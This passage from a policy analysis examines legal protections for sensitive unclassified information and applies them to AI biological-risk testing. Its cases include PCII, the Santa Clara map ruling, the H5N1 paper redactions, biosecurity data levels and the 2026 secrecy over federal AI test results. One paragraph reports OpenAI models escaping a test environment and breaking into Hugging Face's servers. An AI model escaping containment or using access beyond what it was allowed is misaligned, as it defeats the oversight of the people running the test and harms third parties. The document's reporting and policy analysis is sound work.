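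The department acted on all four of GAO's recommendations. It issued the final rule in September 2006, which let officials at other agencies receive submissions on the program's behalf and allowed the program manager to approve types of information in advance. It also published more about what it collected and why. GAO later noted that Maryland, Arizona, California and Massachusetts had earned accreditation, which allows a government body to store PCII. These changes removed some obstacles, but they are not evidence that companies shared more or that their submissions prevented harm.

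An agency asking for findings about AI biological risks could have the same problem. A developer might accept the legal protections but still see no reason to send reports if the agency never responded. It would have a better reason if the agency could tell it, for example, that another company's model had the same weakness, or that the biological information in a transcript was less dangerous than it looked.

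### Santa Clara County's map

In the leading case on PCII, a county tried to use the label for its own records. Santa Clara County, California, kept a detailed digital map of every property's boundaries. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, requested a copy under the state's public records law. The county refused. It was already selling the map, at a price the coalition put at about $250,000 for the whole county.

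The county argued that the map would help terrorists find the pipes of the Hetch Hetchy water system. It had submitted the map to Homeland Security, which validated it as PCII, and the county claimed that federal law now prevented release. It also relied on a general exemption in the state law and argued that it could use copyright to restrict what the coalition did with the map.

Writing for a California appeals court in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, Justice McAdams (2009) rejected the federal government's argument. The Act bars a state or local government from releasing PCII "if provided to" it. The county had given the map to the department and had received nothing from it, so the bar did not apply. McAdams found the same distinction in the federal rule, which repeatedly refers to governments that receive PCII. He wrote that in the submitter's hands,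 "the nature of the information remains unchanged".

AECCafe's *Appeals Court Rejects Santa Clara County's Basemap Data Sale* explains that governments may use PCII only for purposes such as protecting infrastructure. The county's position would therefore also have had the odd result of barring the county from using its own map for ordinary business. The court also adopted a commentator's remark that the department could not serve as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have come to light.

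McAdams then weighed the county's security concerns under state law and found them too weak to justify secrecy. The coalition's expert, Bruce Joffe, said the lines on the map showed the land set aside for the pipes, which was wider than the pipes themselves, and that anyone could find the land's location elsewhere. The county had also sold or licensed the map to 18 organizations, three of them outside government. It released the data in September 2009, according to *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009). It also paid $500,000 in attorney fees, as Ernde (2009) reported in *Big Award In Public Records Case*.

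The decision matters most to public bodies, since public records laws generally do not apply to private companies. If a state university in California tested an AI model and submitted its results as PCII, it could not use the label to refuse a public records request for its own copy. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the ruling, but the wording of the Act supports it.

McAdams's reasoning may also weaken the protection against civil suits. If a submission leaves the submitter's own copy unchanged, it is hard to see why that copy should become unusable in court. The case concerned a different part of the Act, so a company could still rely on Part 29, but a judge might well doubt that Congress meant to keep the submitter's own copy out of civil suits.

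### Is the bargain worth it?

Supporters of the Act argue that companies will describe their weaknesses only if regulators and plaintiffs cannot use the descriptions against them. If the supporters are right, the public loses little from the restriction, because the government would not have received the information without it.

The evidence for this is limited. The cybersecurity officials and the dam case suggest that some owners share more when the law protects them. But the owner in the dam case was a state, and neither account shows that the limit on regulators made the difference. Protection from public release alone might have been enough. Some chemical companies said they spoke frankly with CISA without a limit on regulators, and GAO's 2006 review found that many companies avoided PCII even with all four protections.

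Critics argue that companies can use the Act to shelter damaging facts. Validation does little to prevent this. The program manager checks whether information fits the definition, but does not have to ask whether the company is hiding a violation of the law. Officials may not use the SSI label to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but Part 29 has no equivalent rule. By January 2006 the office had approved 95 percent of the submissions it had decided. It generally rejected the others because paperwork was missing or the information fell outside the definition. In the Santa Clara case, it had validated an entire county map. The trial judge pointed out that the map included harmless details, such as the assessed value of a family home.

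How much a company can hide by submitting information as PCII depends on what regulators can find out for themselves. PCII gives the water company little protection from an inspector who can visit the pumps. It could protect an AI developer much more, because outsiders can test a model once it is public but cannot easily test an earlier version or show what the developer knew before release. If no regulator could demand the developer's test results, the government's only record of them might be the PCII copy, which it could not use to enforce a safety rule.

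The supporters have the better argument when the government could not otherwise get the information and uses it to reduce the danger. But the Act gives almost the same treatment to information that a regulator can already demand, or that an injured person needs to prove what a company knew, and in those cases the critics have the better argument.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

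Congress created similar protections for information about computer attacks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act covers technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, and defensive measures. Like the 2002 Act, it exempts from FOIA what companies share with the government and limits how regulators can use it. It also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing, and it covers sharing with other companies as well as with the government. A rule like that would be useful for the method section of the sample report, because one developer could warn another directly.

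The main weakness of the 2015 Act is that it keeps expiring, whereas the 2002 Act is permanent. The 2015 Act lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Congress revived it briefly but let it lapse again in January 2026 (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). It later came back into force, and in September Congress extended it to December 11.

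On December 8, three days before that deadline, the House introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who also opposed renewing the chemical security program. He insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Paul will lose his committee chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

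A lapse in the 2015 Act does less damage than the chemical security program's lapse did, because a clause in the Act keeps its protections in force for information that companies shared before it expired. The chemical law has no such clause. But a company that discovers an attack during a lapse has to decide whether to share information about it without the Act's protection, and its lawyers may tell it to wait.

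On December 7, 2026, the White House sent agencies a memo telling them to review their cybersecurity reporting rules immediately and encourage companies to share information voluntarily, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Agencies have 12 months to propose ways to reduce the legal risk for companies that come forward, but those companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. That duty answers part of the critics' case against PCII, because a company could not use a report to put off repairs. But unlike a statute, the memo cannot create a FOIA exemption or stop a private person from suing, and a later president could withdraw it.

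## Biological research: the H5N1 papers and select agent records

Transportation, chemical plants and critical infrastructure have each had a law protecting unclassified security information. Biological research has only a narrow one, which covers records about certain laboratories but not their research findings. This became a problem in 2011, when US officials wanted to keep parts of two influenza papers from the public without classifying them.

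### Classified or unrestricted

Federal policy on such findings dates from the Cold War. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Soviet-bloc countries were then trying to acquire American technology. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that a significant amount of it was reaching the Soviet Union, but that open scientific communication contributed little.

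The directive applies to "fundamental research" that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. Research is fundamental if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. Agencies should leave these results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, they must classify the results. An agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards.

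The one exception is for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Under the directive, an agency therefore cannot create a middle category for research findings, between classified and public, without an act of Congress. In a 2012 report for Congress, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Gottron and Shea still described the directive as current policy.

NSDD-189 excludes proprietary research, so it doesn't cover a developer that pays for its own biological tests. But a university team that used a federal grant to test an AI model and planned to publish would probably be doing fundamental research. The agency funding it could classify the results or leave them open.

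### The request to redact two papers

H5N1, a type of bird flu, rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. Two teams with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, found that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted his team's paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to the American journal *Science*.

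The findings showed health officials that a pandemic strain might emerge naturally, but the methods might help someone create one. Scientists call such work "dual-use" research. According to Gottron and Shea, NIH did not realize the results were dual-use until the authors had submitted their papers.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members called the recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the recommendation to the authors and journals. NIH announced this on December 20 in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with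 H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

The department had no power over the journals, so its recommendation was only a request. It had failed to persuade a journal in an earlier dispute over a paper that raised security concerns. This time both journals voluntarily delayed publication, and in January 2012 leading influenza researchers paused some H5N1 experiments for 60 days.

NIH also promised that the government would set up a secure way to share the missing details with people who had a legitimate need. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the work, said that scientists with appropriate credentials would get access and that the details would not be like classified information. Officials were in effect proposing a new kind of sensitive-but-unclassified information when the two papers it would cover were already finished.

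### Obstacles to selective sharing

The plan left basic questions open. Gottron and Shea asked who would store the details, how applicants would be judged, what would happen to a scientist who passed the details on, and how to share them across borders. The SSI, CVI and PCII rules each answer most of these questions. Officials would have had to invent answers for influenza research while the journals waited.

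The advisory board later wrote that many of the difficulties were legal, but didn't name them. FOIA would have been an obvious one. The government already had copies of the papers because its board had reviewed them, and an agency that handed out the missing details would have needed to keep a copy. After *Milner*, it could no longer have used High 2 to refuse a request for those details. Exemption 4 would have been a poor fit because the authors had written up their research to publish it rather than sell it. Exemption 1 would have required classification, which would have shut out most of the scientists the plan was meant to help.

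The government could have left the details with the authors or the journals and asked them to screen applicants. That would have reduced the FOIA problem, but officials would have had no legal power to enforce the arrangement.

Commerce Department export controls cover some technical information, including information related to certain pathogens. Fundamental research is exempt, but only if scientists can share it broadly. Gottron and Shea explain that research loses the exemption if the government requires a national security review before publication. A scientist might then need a license to send the findings abroad, or even to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the United States. Violations can bring fines and imprisonment.

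Gottron and Shea were describing research grants that require such a review. It is less clear how the rules would have applied to a voluntary redaction of finished papers. But the details would have remained unpublished, and many of the people who needed them were abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law, and the Dutch government was conducting its own review.

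In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers, including the researchers and representatives of countries with H5N1 outbreaks. Some participants said there was no practical way to limit access. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health officials needed the information urgently. It preferred full disclosure once there was a plan to explain the research to the public and laboratory safety had been reviewed.

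The meeting's report also noted that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed, because the research methods were not new. Even a well-designed access system could not have prevented this.

WHO was also concerned that if the United States restricted the papers, countries that had supplied samples of influenza viruses might stop doing so. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share these samples and receive some of the benefits of the research in return, and the restrictions would withhold what scientists had learned from them.

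### The board's reversal

The advisory board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. It read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of the virus. It then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the revised papers did not appear to provide information that would enable near-term misuse. They also thought the findings would be more useful for tracking the virus than they had first believed, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The lack of a sharing mechanism was not the board's main stated reason, though the majority called such a mechanism a critical need for future findings that would be too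 dangerous to publish.

NIH director Francis Collins gave much the same account on April 20, when he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. He said the board based its recommendation on the papers' value for influenza surveillance and on the judgment that they did not appear to enable direct misuse.

There is also evidence that the missing mechanism mattered. Gottron and Shea wrote that doubts about limited distribution helped prompt the second review, and that the board never ranked its reasons. One of those reasons was the damage redaction would do to international cooperation. That damage would have been smaller if health officials in other countries could have obtained the full papers promptly, but without a mechanism, the details had to be withheld from them as well as from the public.

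The documents therefore suggest that the lack of a mechanism for restricted sharing made redaction harder to defend, but not that it forced the board to change its mind. It probably made little difference for Kawaoka's paper, because even the six dissenters thought that paper's data would be less directly useful to someone planning harm. For Fouchier's paper, some of the 12 members in the majority might have preferred restricted sharing if it had been available. The dissenters, who believed that his paper would enable misuse and that its benefits would come slowly, voted to withhold it even though no such mechanism existed.

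One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, charged that officials had picked the meeting's agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota research center he directed. NIH rejected the charge, and its official Amy Patterson replied that members had received a draft agenda in advance and that she could find no comments from him, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Her reply does not show that the speakers were balanced. NIH had funded the research and was also running the review of whether to publish it, so suspicion was likely whatever the agenda.

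*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, announced that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers. *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know them.

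Patterson wrote in April that the government was still developing a sharing mechanism. A policy issued in March directed agencies to review the projects they funded for dual-use research of concern before researchers had finished papers. NIH checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and identified 10 as dual-use research of concern. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could classify the research, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily. Officials could therefore expect earlier warning of a problem, but they still could not require protection for unclassified findings.

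For the sample AI report, the developer and the agency could also agree before testing begins on who will receive the transcripts, so they would not have to negotiate after discovering something alarming.

### Records on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Congress has protected some unclassified biological information. The government maintains a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and laboratories must register to hold them. A law passed in 2002, after the previous year's anthrax attacks, exempts some of the resulting records from FOIA. The exemption, 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), covers:

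- registration and transfer documents, and information from them that would reveal who holds a particular agent or where;
- the national database of registrations, and similar compilations with details of particular sites;
- the security measures at a particular site or for a particular transfer;
- notices of a theft, loss or accidental release;
- parts of inspection reports that identify a laboratory or its agents, if the agency decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

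A nearly identical provision in 7 U.S.C. 8401(h) covers agents that threaten animals and plants, including highly dangerous forms of bird flu.

Congress requires agencies to withhold registration forms, whether or not they can show that releasing a particular form would be dangerous. Agencies have to judge the danger of release only for inspection reports. Like the SSI statute, these provisions are old enough that they do not have to cite the Exemption 3 paragraph, and they do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress.

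The exemption covers only certain records about who holds a listed agent, how they guard it, or what has gone wrong. It does not cover scientific findings, even about a listed pathogen. The statute expressly leaves agencies' other FOIA duties unchanged, including for other information about the listed agents. In 2012 the exemption would have kept a federal record of the security measures at Kawaoka's laboratory from a FOIA requester, but it did not protect the methods in his paper.

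This division makes sense for a law about physical materials. A thief needs to know where a pathogen is and how to reach it, and Congress could protect that information without restricting what scientists publish. Officials can also tell fairly clearly from the list of agents which laboratories the law covers.

A list of pathogens works less well for controlling knowledge. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that lists help control access to whole organisms. But they argue that tests of AI models should focus on what a model can do, because a fixed list can miss new dangers and give a false sense of security. A legal definition based on capabilities would cover more of those dangers, but officials would have to use more judgment to apply it.

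### Biosecurity data levels

One proposal would create the middle category that officials lacked in 2012, but for AI training data rather than scientific papers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that a small part of new biological data could help AI models learn to design dangerous pathogens. They cite two biological models that performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. One of the models improved when some of the same researchers later trained it on the excluded kind of data.

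The proposal sorts data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model might learn from the data. Each higher level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
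| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Unusually dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems that let them analyze data without taking it away. Staff could check results before releasing them. The EPA's reading rooms for accident scenarios are similar, although visitors can leave with handwritten notes.

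Several parts of the proposal would prevent problems that arose with H5N1. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, instead of when a paper was ready. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, because Bloomfield and colleagues think agencies that fund research may not be objective about its risks. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, whereas the 2012 policy covered only research the government funded or conducted. Scientists would have guaranteed response times and a right to appeal.

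The proposal does not address FOIA. A federal agency that held the data would need an exemption to withhold it. A law creating the board could provide one if it cited the Exemption 3 paragraph.

If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first rules itself. Such rules would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which allows restrictions on unclassified fundamental research only under a statute. NIH could still ask scientists to cooperate voluntarily, or the president could change the directive.

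The restrictions could also delay the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for pathogens causing a significant outbreak. But the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, before anyone knew there would be a pandemic. Companies were designing vaccines within weeks. An expert panel might not have met in time to grant an exception. An automatic exception for newly discovered outbreaks would be faster, but it would release some data before anyone had assessed the danger.

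### Hazardous knowledge in public papers

Critics also argue that restrictions come too late because much hazardous knowledge is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that no one can take back dangerous data once it reaches the open web. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit AI models much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

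Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material is public. They collected 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before peer review. A keyword search found 2,361 that mentioned relevant pathogens, techniques or policies. An AI model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these against 17 criteria, such as whether the research might make a pathogen more harmful, and flagged 232 papers.

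That is 23 percent of a group already selected for sensitive subjects. If the other papers from the keyword search were similar, the flagged papers would make up about 1 percent of the whole collection. The count also depends heavily on which AI model scores the papers. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score about one-sixth as high. Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the results on a large scale, and they say their method measures what information is available, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

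The study supports the view that sensitive information appears in public papers, but it is weak evidence against the data levels. An abstract can report that a change to a virus had some effect without including the thousands of measurements an AI model would need to learn from. Bloomfield and colleagues also limit their controls to new data, which avoids a hopeless attempt to recall what is already public.

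Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some AI models can make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. This is a more serious difficulty for their proposal, which assumes that models also need laboratory data linking those sequences to a virus's behavior. If future models can learn enough from sequences already online, controls on new laboratory data will achieve much less.

The danger of the transcripts in the sample AI report would depend only partly on whether the information in them was already public. Experts might find every fact in published papers, but the answers could still help someone cause harm if the model had found the relevant facts, corrected the person's mistakes, and explained how the facts fit together.

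## Federal AI test results in 2026: unclassified and unpublished

In 2012 officials could only ask the two journals to hold back the H5N1 details, because the journals controlled publication. Federal agencies that test AI models hold the results themselves, so they can decline to publish them, at least until someone files a FOIA request. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped publishing test results and kept its rules for reviewing new models private. After a nonprofit sued for the rules, the administration sent it a list of the exemptions it was relying on to withhold them.

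Much of the testing takes place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release.

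The measurements cover "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government produces these benchmarks itself, so they meet the ownership condition for classification, which a developer's report normally does not meet.

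Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organizations that get early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order does not call for the framework to be classified, and it says nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

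Under the order, the government will follow "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, nondisclosure, use, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property protection when it gets access to a model. The requirements on use could reassure a company that worries about regulators, but the order leaves the terms to the framework. The provision covers access to models and does not mention test results.

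Even a well-drafted promise would have limits, because a president cannot create a FOIA exemption by executive order, and this order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer could still cite the promise as an assurance of privacy under Exemption 4, especially if its agreement with the government named the test results.

The Congressional Research Service's July analysis of the order, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that participating companies might face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, as the chemical security records may have done.

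### What covers biological tests

The order never mentions biology. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model. The most capable models tend to be strong in both biology and hacking, so the government may well receive them under the framework anyway, though not because of their biological abilities.

Biological testing relies on older and looser arrangements. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, it told the institute to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity. CAISI does this through voluntary agreements with developers, which it expanded a month before the order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Congressional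 Research Service describes as giving the institute access to major new models before and after release, did not require it to publish its findings.

An agreement can bind its signers but cannot override FOIA, so the protection for a biological result depends on who produced it. If a developer runs the test and gives CAISI the report, the agency can try to withhold it under Exemption 4. That exemption is much weaker if CAISI runs the test itself, because the agency did not obtain the result from a company, just as the Veterans Administration did not obtain its hearing aid data from the manufacturers.

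A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), could help CAISI protect its own results. It lets an agency withhold, for up to five years, information produced in joint research with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement. Federal laboratories often use these agreements, and a testing agreement would have to be one to qualify. The information must also be something that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information if a company had supplied it. Five years is long enough to repair a model's safeguards, but the biological content of a transcript could still be dangerous when the protection ended.

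The government can also classify its own biological test results, but few of the engineers and biologists who need the results could then read them. If a biological result is neither classified nor covered by a commercial exemption, no rule protects it because of the harm it could do.

### The instruction to stop publishing

CAISI had been publishing some of its work. It released evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, comparing their abilities with those of American models and describing security weaknesses.

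On June 9, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The *Journal*'s sources said the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

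White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but this did not explain the pause. Some officials thought the order had given another group work that CAISI was already doing. A dispute over who was in charge may therefore have contributed to the pause as much as any danger in the reports.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he supported the NSA's role and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on its findings, and that its DeepSeek reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

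Budd's qualification suggests a better rule than a general pause. Concern about biological weapons is a good reason to withhold transcripts, and sometimes methods, but not to withhold every evaluation. Like the scores in the sample biological report, the DeepSeek reports are useful to buyers and rival developers and can be written without explaining how to cause harm.

The pause was still in place five months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might change or mute findings to suit the AI industry.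 Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The story contains no example of an altered finding. But while the center publishes nothing, outsiders have no way to spot one.

### A finished framework that no one could read

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished. The official would not describe its contents and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios first reported the remark, which also appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the filing that opened the lawsuit over the framework. Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

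Some details emerged the next day, when the White House met with leading technology companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt "open" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This is a significant gap for biological risk because a developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

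The administration's critics also doubted that the framework was voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to two of its models within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. After seeing this, a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse a request for access, whatever the order says about licenses. Confidentiality terms would then matter more, because the company would be less able to protect its findings by withholding them.

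### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury Department. It asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July under the same executive order.

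Protect Democracy's case is about the rules for testing. The group did not ask for test results, so a victory would not make CAISI's biological evaluations public. It said in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its records request because new models were passing through the review every few weeks. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), after three weeks no agency had agreed to expedite the request or produced a record. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington, asking it to order the agencies to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

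The government then released 132 heavily redacted pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was surprised by the prompt response but described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. In a joint status report filed on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework itself, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

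That agreement did not produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On October 30 the cyber director's office, writing for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that the office supplied.

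| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for companies taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for both programs. By early November no court had ruled on any of these claims.

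### How well the exemptions fit

**Exemption 1** covers properly classified records. The government's letter said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or the framework may have been classified later. If it was classified after the FOIA request arrived, the 2009 classification order required the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official to be personally involved in the classification or to direct it.

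The government would also have to explain how it shared the information. Protect Democracy alleges that a select group of AI companies received the framework. The 28 messages also went to AI companies. Some AI company employees have security clearances, so the claim could be sound. But if uncleared staff received the same text, a judge would have reason to doubt it.

**Exemption 3** requires a statute, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act protects the threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. But the framework is a set of rules the government wrote, and a list of approved partners is not obviously either one. The statute seems a poor fit unless the records would reveal protected information, as the government may argue.

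The Act would be a worse fit for biological findings because it is about threats to computer systems. It might protect the technical details of a method that defeats a model's safeguards, but not a transcript about a pathogen.

**Exemption 5** covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The letter claims three privileges, which protect deliberations before a decision, presidential communications, and legal advice. The case for withholding the draft executive order is strong under all three. The case for withholding the framework is weaker, because the deliberative privilege doesn't cover final policy and officials had announced that the framework was finished.

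The presidential privilege can cover final documents, but it also has limits. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge of the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers. If the administration gave its framework to companies, Protect Democracy has an even stronger argument that the document circulated too widely for the privilege to apply. Exemption 5 would also do little to protect the sample biological report, since a company's report to an agency is not an internal government communication.

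Exemption 4 is the government's most convincing claim for withholding the 28 messages. The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. Companies normally keep such lists private, and a competitor could use them to win customers. But the government helped select the partners, and its decision to approve one is its own information. A judge might ask whether the government could release the names of approved partners without revealing the rest of a customer list.

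### Reasons for the secrecy and objections to it

The administration's stated reasons are national security and the protection of business information. Another possible reason is that a developer or foreign government that knew exactly how the review worked might find ways around it. That would justify hiding the benchmarks, which the order already classifies, but it is a weaker reason for hiding deadlines, eligibility rules and confidentiality terms.

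Protect Democracy argues that secrecy favors insiders because large developers know the rules, while smaller competitors can't tell why a partner was chosen or how to become one. It also argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen. Two months after the framework was finished, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

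Independent testers object that, without published federal results, they cannot tell whether the government's review looked for the kinds of failures they are working on. One such failure occurred in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy cites this as evidence that prompt publication helps others fix problems.

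The example supports publishing more about how tests work and what went wrong, but not publishing everything, because a biological transcript may be harmful in a way that an account of a past computer attack is not. The critics' case is strongest for the framework, because it was shared with the companies it governs and it should be possible to explain its rules without describing a weapon. As with TSA's over-marking, labeling material that is merely embarrassing or inconvenient makes people doubt the label even when the material deserves protection.

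Keeping the framework secret can also hurt the developers it is supposed to reassure. Outside biologists and smaller testing companies that might contribute findings cannot read the framework's confidentiality terms, though a company deciding whether to join presumably can.

### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

The government once planned to collect biological test results under a much stronger law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers over industry for national defense, and section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden relied on the Act in his 2023 executive order on AI, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. The order mentioned red-team tests of whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons.

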